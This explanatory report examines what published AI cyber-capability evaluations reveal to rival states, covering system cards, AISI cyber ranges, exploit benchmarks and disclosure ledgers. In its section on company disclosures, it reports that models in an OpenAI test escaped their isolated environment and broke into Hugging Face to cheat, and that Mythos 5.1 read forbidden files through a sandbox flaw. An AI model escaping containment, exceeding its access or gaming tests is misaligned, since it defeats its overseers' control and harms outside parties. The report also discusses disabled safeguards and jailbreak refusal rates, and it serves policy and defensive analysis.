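# Published tests of AI hacking ability as information for rival states

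## What is published about AI hacking ability and what a rival can learn from it

Large language models can find flaws in software and write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to take control of a program or machine. Since about 2023, AI companies, government institutes and independent testers have measured how well the models do this by testing them on deliberately vulnerable programs, simulated company networks and, more recently, real software. They publish much of what they find for customers, network defenders, lawmakers and safety researchers, but anyone can read it, including analysts who work for a rival government. This became a practical policy matter in 2026, when the models improved sharply and the US government ordered its own classified test in June.

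### Who publishes, and for whom

Most of the detail comes from the developers, who publish a system card with each major model describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. The cyber section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers six automated benchmarks, hacking exercises that OpenAI's own experts supervised, and results from an outside firm. Companies publish this material partly because they have committed to doing so. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk and uses thresholds of ability or harm to decide when the company must test further or add safeguards. OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical", its top level, which is for models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit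 them without human help. OpenAI addressed its early warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), to the public and the safety and security communities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is also meant for industry and the public. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, has assessed Chinese models and published their scores alongside those of American models. A US halt on public reports later disrupted this practice.

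Outside testers also publish results. They include university teams that build public benchmarks, research groups such as Lyptus Research, and firms such as Irregular, which developers bring in to attack their models. Their readers are mostly other researchers, security professionals, and developers who might want their services.

These publishers choose every word they release, but they don't write for foreign intelligence services, so what a rival learns from them is disclosed inadvertently rather than leaked. They do consider misuse, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for that reason. Withholding details guards against criminals who would copy an attack, but it does little against an analyst who only wants to know how strong the model is.

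Such an analyst has few other sources. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (2026), written for defenders, lists six sources of intelligence on AI hacking, including published evaluations, the forensics of real break-ins and model providers' usage logs. The logs are the most detailed, but private companies hold them. Without espionage, a foreign service can use only the public sources.

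Tests of AI hacking ability could have been kept secret, as some tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge are. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) presents cyber results in open charts, but the same post describes the US National Nuclear Security Administration testing Anthropic's model Claude for nuclear and radiological knowledge in a classified environment because the subject is sensitive.

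### The main tests

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. CAISI's public collection, CTF-Archive, contains 285 difficult tasks of this kind from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. The results are easy to score, but the format is artificial because the model is told that there is something to find, and its training data may have included published solutions. The tasks also become too easy quickly. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of one set, written for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of it, and by September 2026 OpenAI had retired its own internal set for this reason.

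A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must chain many steps into a complete attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and AISI counts how many steps it completes.

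Exploit-development benchmarks give a model a known flaw, rather than asking it to find one, and test how well it can build an attack. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives one flaw and the patch that fixes it, then builds the strongest attack it can. A grader checks for 16 separate achievements, ranging from reaching the faulty code, through reading and writing memory, to running code of the attacker's choice (arbitrary code execution). OpenAI pools five attempts per flaw and gives full marks if any of them achieves arbitrary code execution.

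Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI distrusts the score. When Astra was given a flaw from 2023, it failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to get in. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra also far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version, and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them).

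A time horizon expresses a model's test scores as human working time. AISI assigns each of its short cyber tasks the time an expert would need, using actual timings for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing successive models shows how fast the horizon is growing. If it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied annual growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

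Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the time horizon of two leading models at about three hours, but at a 50% success rate, so that figure is not comparable with AISI's 16 minutes.

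### Token budgets and safeguards

Two choices by the tester can move a score a long way without any change in the model.

The token budget caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. Older models got stuck early, so extra tokens helped little, but models released since November 2025 keep making progress. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. An average run at the larger budget cost around $10, so a government could afford a higher cap.

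Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token cap cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, puts the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the preceding year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI kept the small budget for its trend estimates because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. A foreign reader who takes the published doubling time at face value will therefore underestimate the pace of improvement, but can correct for this after reading the methods section.

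Testers also choose which safeguards to leave on. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and place filters and monitors around it. Testers who want to know the most a model can do switch some of these off. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, CAISI ran three American models with the surrounding filters disabled and the trained refusals still in place. It also disabled the filters on American models when it studied another Chinese model, Kimi K3. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards for its newest range test, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

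Refusals can badly distort a score. The clearest example is a biology test in the Astra system card, where the model scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. Without refusals, its score would fall somewhere between the two.

A foreign government with an account can freely test the public version of a model, but it cannot switch off the developer's filters. The score with safeguards off is therefore the result it would have had the most trouble finding out alone. That score is probably also the closest public guide to what the developer's home government could do with an unrestricted copy.

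### What a foreign analyst can extract

A rival can learn five things from published tests of AI hacking ability: how capable the models are, how fast that ability is growing, how large the gap is between them and the rival's own models, which methods produced the results, and where the publisher's own systems are weak.

System cards and reports from the testers who work with the companies are the best source on the level of AI hacking ability, because they cover tests of new models on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on 226 challenges in attacking current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. An analyst planning defences might value those failures more than the successes, because the failures indicate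 where protection still holds.

Growth is harder to measure from a system card, which mostly compares a new model with the one before it, than from the same test repeated over years, as AISI has done. Leaving out any single model moves AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0, so the series is fairly robust. It is weaker for long tasks, because only six take eight hours or more. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were also well above the trend.

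A rival can learn how far behind it is most directly from official assessments of its own models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI, using different tests, estimated that leading open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Chinese developers can also make the comparison themselves when a benchmark is public, as Z.ai did for its next model in August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

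Methods appear mainly in system cards and in the institutes' technical posts. OpenAI described how Astra broke into a widely used browser. It ran the model in its standard coding-agent software at the highest effort setting, with up to 64 subordinate agents, web access, source code and common debugging tools. The first success took 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some production protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12. OpenAI withheld the product's name and the workings of the exploit, but a foreign laboratory could still try the published setup on its own system and would know roughly how long OpenAI's runs took. AISI's finding that newer models do better with large budgets could also help that laboratory get more out of its system.

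Company documents are almost the only publications that reveal weaknesses in the publisher's own systems. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests models on software resembling what OpenAI runs internally. Astra broke four of five runtimes (the programs that execute code), five of fourteen file parsers and one of three proxies that control outgoing traffic. OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software and stated that its security does not rely on these components. The results are therefore of modest practical use to an intruder, though they do show which type of component was easiest to break.

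OpenAI also published refusal rates from a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model past its refusals. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that about four in ten requests got past Sol's own refusals.

OpenAI made the most serious disclosure of this kind in July 2026, after an accident. It revealed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the incident. Any foreign intelligence service that read the account learned that OpenAI's containment had failed.

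### A model's score and a state's ability

A model's score depends on the test conditions, which can make it look more or less capable than it is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that in AISI's newest range no security team was watching and a set-up error gave the model a head start. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, the testers had disabled the sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page, so the attack alone would not have taken over an ordinary browser. Tight budgets, simple tools and the model's remaining refusals, by contrast, lower the score. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound. AISI wrote in May 2026 that its evidence left open how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

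Better tests would narrow that uncertainty, but they would not measure the abilities of the state using the model. CSIS compares everything an actor can draw on (expertise, money, infrastructure, access and personnel) to a ladder, and the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI adds rungs to the ladder. A novice may need nearly all of them, while a state's cyber service already has most of the ladder and may gain mainly speed and scale. A model with a given score therefore helps the two in quite different ways, and an outsider who does not know how much of the ladder a service already has cannot work out what the service can now do.

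Company tests are also poorly suited to this question. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks concentrate on help for low-skilled attackers and on fully automated attacks, and generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups. A rival would probably most like to know how much Astra would add to an experienced American cyber unit, but the published tests do not measure this. They also do not show whether such a unit has the model, has permission to use it, or has any target in mind. An analyst who judges American operations from 86 solved challenges is guessing at all of this and could be wrong in either direction. The unit might have no access to the model, or it might run it with larger budgets and better tools than any tester has described.

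## Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and declined to put it on general sale, largely because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and was the company's first for a model that ordinary customers could not buy. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, covered the hacking results in more depth in a separate post. Foreign governments could therefore read a great deal about a model they had no authorised way to test.

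Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, after several weeks of work with existing partners, software maintainers and the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

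### The results

Most of the older tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench, a public test set, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a model gets a short description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview did so in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

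The gap was much wider when the model had to build an exploit. Anthropic made a test from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and that Mozilla, its developer, had since fixed. The model gets five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 in all. It has to work out which crashes an attacker could use and turn one into code that copies a secret file. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

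That comparison became the best-known figure in the announcement, but Anthropic also published two qualifications to it. The test ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences of the full browser, and almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, however, it exploited only four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The 181 successes are therefore better evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit flaws reliably than that it can exploit many different ones.

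Another internal test covers about a thousand open-source projects. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single tier 3 crash, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic gave most weight to zero-days, flaws that nobody knew about, because a model cannot have memorised them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Their examples include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that let an attacker anywhere on the internet take full control of certain servers.

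Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities with little human help. Staff put the model in an isolated container with the target's source code and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. It found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw in several hours with no further help, whereas an outside firm had needed to guide Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. Researchers were more involved in the most elaborate browser attacks. The model built the first stage alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe.

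The work was also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. One exploit for known flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

Anthropic also reported failures. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. It also found a flaw in the software that separates customers' virtual machines from one another, but could not build a working attack. Outside testers, whom the system card does not name, saw it finish a corporate network simulation that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment and found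 no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulations had no active defenders. The model was still improving when it hit the token limit, so these results are a lower bound on its ability.

### What Anthropic held back

When the announcement came out, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic described the rest in outline or only counted them. It reported "thousands" of high- and critical-severity flaws, based on the model's own severity ratings. To check those ratings, contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed with the model's exact rating in 89% of cases.

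Readers could not verify claims about flaws that Anthropic would not identify, so Anthropic published cryptographic commitments. These are short strings of characters that a hash function produces from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from its string, or find a different document that produces the same string. Anthropic listed 15 strings for reports and exploits it said it held, and promised to publish each document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline would have been 20 August.

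A hash proves only that Anthropic had some file on a given date, and Carlini and colleagues concede that readers cannot know whether the file is empty until they see it. The labels beside the hashes, however, included a smartphone lock-screen bypass, exploit chains for web browsers and flaws in cryptography libraries. A foreign analyst could learn from them which kinds of product had been found vulnerable, but not which specific products.

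In May Anthropic turned the list into a public dashboard and ledger. Its first totals were 1,596 flaws reported across 281 open-source projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, according to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had patched 629.

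Anthropic discloses each entry in the ledger in stages. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, readers see only a hash and a date. Once it has sent the report, the entry also shows the severity and the date of discovery. The project and type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes, and readers can then check the full details against the original hash, using the procedure in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The usual window is 90 days, but Anthropic aims for seven when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using a flaw.

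Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May says that some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. The November totals imply a resulting backlog of roughly 4,450 flaws that Anthropic had reported but did not know to be fixed, plus others that it had confirmed but not yet reported. A rival cannot find those flaws from the ledger, but it can see that one company holds a large private collection of them, which gives it a reason to try to steal the collection.

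### Reading the documents from abroad

A foreign analyst would have learned most about how capable Mythos was, particularly at building exploits. Better bug-finding was predictable, because AISI's February estimate already pointed to rapid improvement and anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6 and see what it found. Internal drafts about Mythos had also leaked. On 26 March Fortune told Anthropic that it had found them in an unsecured data store, according to a chronology by bra-khet. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Cybersecurity Capabilities* notes that the drafts claimed much higher cybersecurity scores but gave no benchmark numbers or methods.

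The trend did not point to a jump from two Firefox exploits to 181. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Only Anthropic could have disclosed the costs and the failures, too. Public records would have been a poor substitute. In April, the security firm VulnCheck searched the main public catalogue of flaws and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited to Glasswing.

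Within weeks, outside evidence also showed an improvement over earlier models, as Anthropic had reported. AISI ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over earlier ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given both organizations access to the model, so a rival without that access still could not repeat the work.

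The documents are weaker evidence of how fast hacking ability is growing. The system card does reveal that Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, which gives a rival a rough idea of how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) included a measure that showed faster growth. Models attacked copies of 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and the researchers added up the simulated theft. For recent Claude models, the total was doubling every 0.7 months. An analyst should not extrapolate from that rate, because it implies growth of more than a hundred-thousandfold in a year and Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12 contracts.

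The same post was more useful for measuring Mythos Preview's lead. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran code of its choice for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard setup, though one did so for two flaws with its own proprietary tools. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per task and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. A foreign laboratory that runs the same benchmarks can compare its own model with these results. Cheng and colleagues also expected models of this strength to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, which gave rivals Anthropic's estimate of how long the lead would last. A Chinese website carried a summary and translation, *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), dated one day after the original.

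Anthropic explained how it tested the model but disclosed less about how it built it. The search for flaws used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, with short prompts and many parallel runs, which any competent laboratory could imitate. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This may be the most valuable information in the post for a rival, because it suggests that a company working on better coding models will also improve their hacking ability without a separate programme. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the model's unusual overall progress to specific advances by human researchers, but it withheld the details as too sensitive and shared more only with outside reviewers.

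The system card explains that automated monitors checked partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything, so that defenders could work freely. An intruder with a partner's account would therefore have been monitored but not automatically blocked, and the Glasswing page named a dozen companies with such accounts. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that unauthorised users did reach the restricted model, helped by information from a data breach.

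### Why publish, and was it marketing?

Anthropic's main reason for publishing was to warn defenders. Carlini and colleagues expected other developers to reach the same level, and they wanted software companies to patch faster and start using existing models to find flaws. They withheld technical details of unpatched flaws. They explained two Linux exploits step by step, judging that this added no risk because the flaws had been patched for over a year. But they also explained the exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, which the model had only just found. The system card gives a second reason, that Anthropic needed to document the model while it developed safeguards for successors it could sell.

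Critics described the announcement as marketing. Tom's Hardware called it a sales pitch, noted that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on 198 manual reviews, and compared it to OpenAI's 2019 warnings about its own work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to being asked for trust without details. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cyber section of the system card does not count the zero-days, list them or break them down by severity. Anthropic later expanded Glasswing a day after sharing its plans to become a public company, as 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* noted, and the timing did not help counter the charge of marketing.

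The complaint about the 198 reviews was partly right. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the close agreement in the first sample did not last. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws with these ratings would be high or critical, which still supports the claim of "thousands".

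*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck audit of the ledger about five months after launch, found that software maintainers rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity also found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic lowered some of its own totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. An analyst who took the first severity ratings at face value would have overestimated the model, though Garrity still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws.

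Schneier's claim that other models were just as good is harder to settle. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and went on sale without a catastrophe. The sceptics may be right that Mythos Preview had no lead in finding flaws, which many models do well. There is much better evidence, from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that it led in exploiting them.

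If the ability was real, the announcement could also advertise a weapon. Any intelligence service could read that an American company had a system that wrote browser exploits, and could learn what a run cost and who had access. Anthropic replied that many companies would soon build such models, so silence would mainly have kept defenders unprepared. GPT-5.5, released the same month, supports the prediction about other companies. But Anthropic could have warned defenders that exploits had become cheap and fast without disclosing that the monitors blocked nothing.

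### How Anthropic documented later models

Anthropic released the next model in June in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that route cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, went to trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair places Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September.

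| System card | Whole cyber section | Capability results | Safeguard tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 7 pages | about 6 | none | Cybench, CyberGym, Firefox 147, unnamed outside testers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | 12 pages | about 7 | about 4 | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym, Firefox 147, AISI |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | 14 pages | about 6 | about 7 | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym |

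The cyber section doubled in length between April and September, but nearly all of the growth went to tests of the safeguards rather than capability results. By September, Anthropic had dropped the separate account of AISI's capability tests that appeared in June. But it kept the Firefox test and the large open-source test (OSS-Fuzz) from one generation to the next, so a foreign analyst can now follow the same measurements over time. Anthropic also ranks its weaker models against the restricted one. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, it placed that model below Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and all three far below Mythos 5.

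Anthropic wrote more about its own problems in the September card. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests, and linked to a redacted risk report for the reasoning. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had used a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach.

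By then, Fable 5.1's filters let any customer search source code for flaws, so a foreign government with an account could measure that ability itself rather than depend on Anthropic for the information. The filters still restricted building exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview had stood out, and Anthropic and the testers it chose remained the main source of information about that skill.

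## The UK AI Security Institute's running series of cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has measured AI hacking ability since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI work with it voluntarily, often give it models before they go on sale, and let it switch off the models' filters. AISI has no model to sell, and it runs the same tests on competing companies' products, so a foreign analyst can use its reports to check the companies' claims about their own models. Because AISI keeps publishing results, the analyst can also estimate how fast the models are improving.

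### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's capture-the-flag set has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI built the harder ones with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. They include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), exploiting memory flaws and unpacking disguised malware. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time.

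Each of those tasks tests one skill, so AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range rather than on the industrial equipment.

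OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced almost the same results within weeks. It scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and failed on Cooling Tower. Other recent models were well behind, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. AISI concluded that hacking ability was a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, and Anthropic had explained Mythos Preview the same way. A rival arguably learned more from this second report than from the first. The first result could have come from a technique that only Anthropic knew, but a similar result from a competitor so soon afterwards suggested that any laboratory with a good enough general model would reach the same hacking ability.

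In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished both before. A foreign intelligence service that followed only product launches would have missed this improvement, because the model's name had not changed.

AISI deliberately built a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no such path and follows many standard defensive practices. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ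 that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

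AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no model had been expected to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Foreign governments thus learned what the models could do and that British officials had underestimated them.

### The growth rate

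AISI repeats the same tasks, so its results give a growth rate that a foreign planner can use to estimate what an adversary's models will do next year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Over two years, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow 8 times at the first rate and about 34 times at the second. If the February rate held, a planner who relied on the November figure would underestimate that length by a factor of more than four.

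Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. Reaching eight hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Under the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, it completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

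Those six tasks do not establish an eight-hour time horizon, however. AISI's July study of token budgets put the best models' horizon at roughly two hours under the same limit. In May, AISI could not say how far the two models were above the trend, because their success rates were near 100% and its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Its estimate of the growth rate therefore became less precise as growth seemed to speed up. AISI also left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

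Zero Energy did not solve this problem. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from its ranges, and in May it had too few to do so. The December results support AISI's statement that progress since April has been "striking", but they don't give a new doubling time.

A rival could also have estimated the growth rate without AISI. METR, a research non-profit, tests models on software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. From METR's results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or about sevenfold growth a year. Lyptus Research's estimate for hacking itself is similar, at 5.7 months. AISI mainly added evidence about models that the rival could not test. Anthropic blocked access to Mythos Preview from China, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

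### How far an analyst could rely on the results

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The Wilson interval, a common method for estimating the plausible values of the true rate, is centred on (s + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) for s successes in n attempts at 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 4.92/13.84, or about 36%, and the margin is 25 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The table applies the same calculation to AISI's other cyber range results.

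| Model | Range | Solved | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

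The first three rows overlap too much to rank the models. In its May post, AISI gave GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10 rather than 2, which would tie it with the first version of Mythos Preview. Both models also averaged around 22 steps, a more informative measure than the number of complete successes because it includes failed attempts. The expert tasks do not separate them either. AISI put Mythos Preview at 73% in its first report and at 68.6% in a chart published with the GPT-5.5 results. That change is larger than the gap between the two models in the later chart, a gap that AISI considered within the margin of error.

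The Zero Energy results are much firmer. An analyst can be confident that both Astra models solve that network most of the time and that GPT-5.6 Sol is far worse at it. But all the runs were on one network, so they measure how reliable the models are there, not how many other networks they could break into.

The test conditions matter more than the small samples. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. Zero Energy had stronger security controls but still no human defenders, and a configuration error helped the models. An intelligence service that expects to face a competent security team would have to discount all these results, and AISI has published nothing that indicates by how much.

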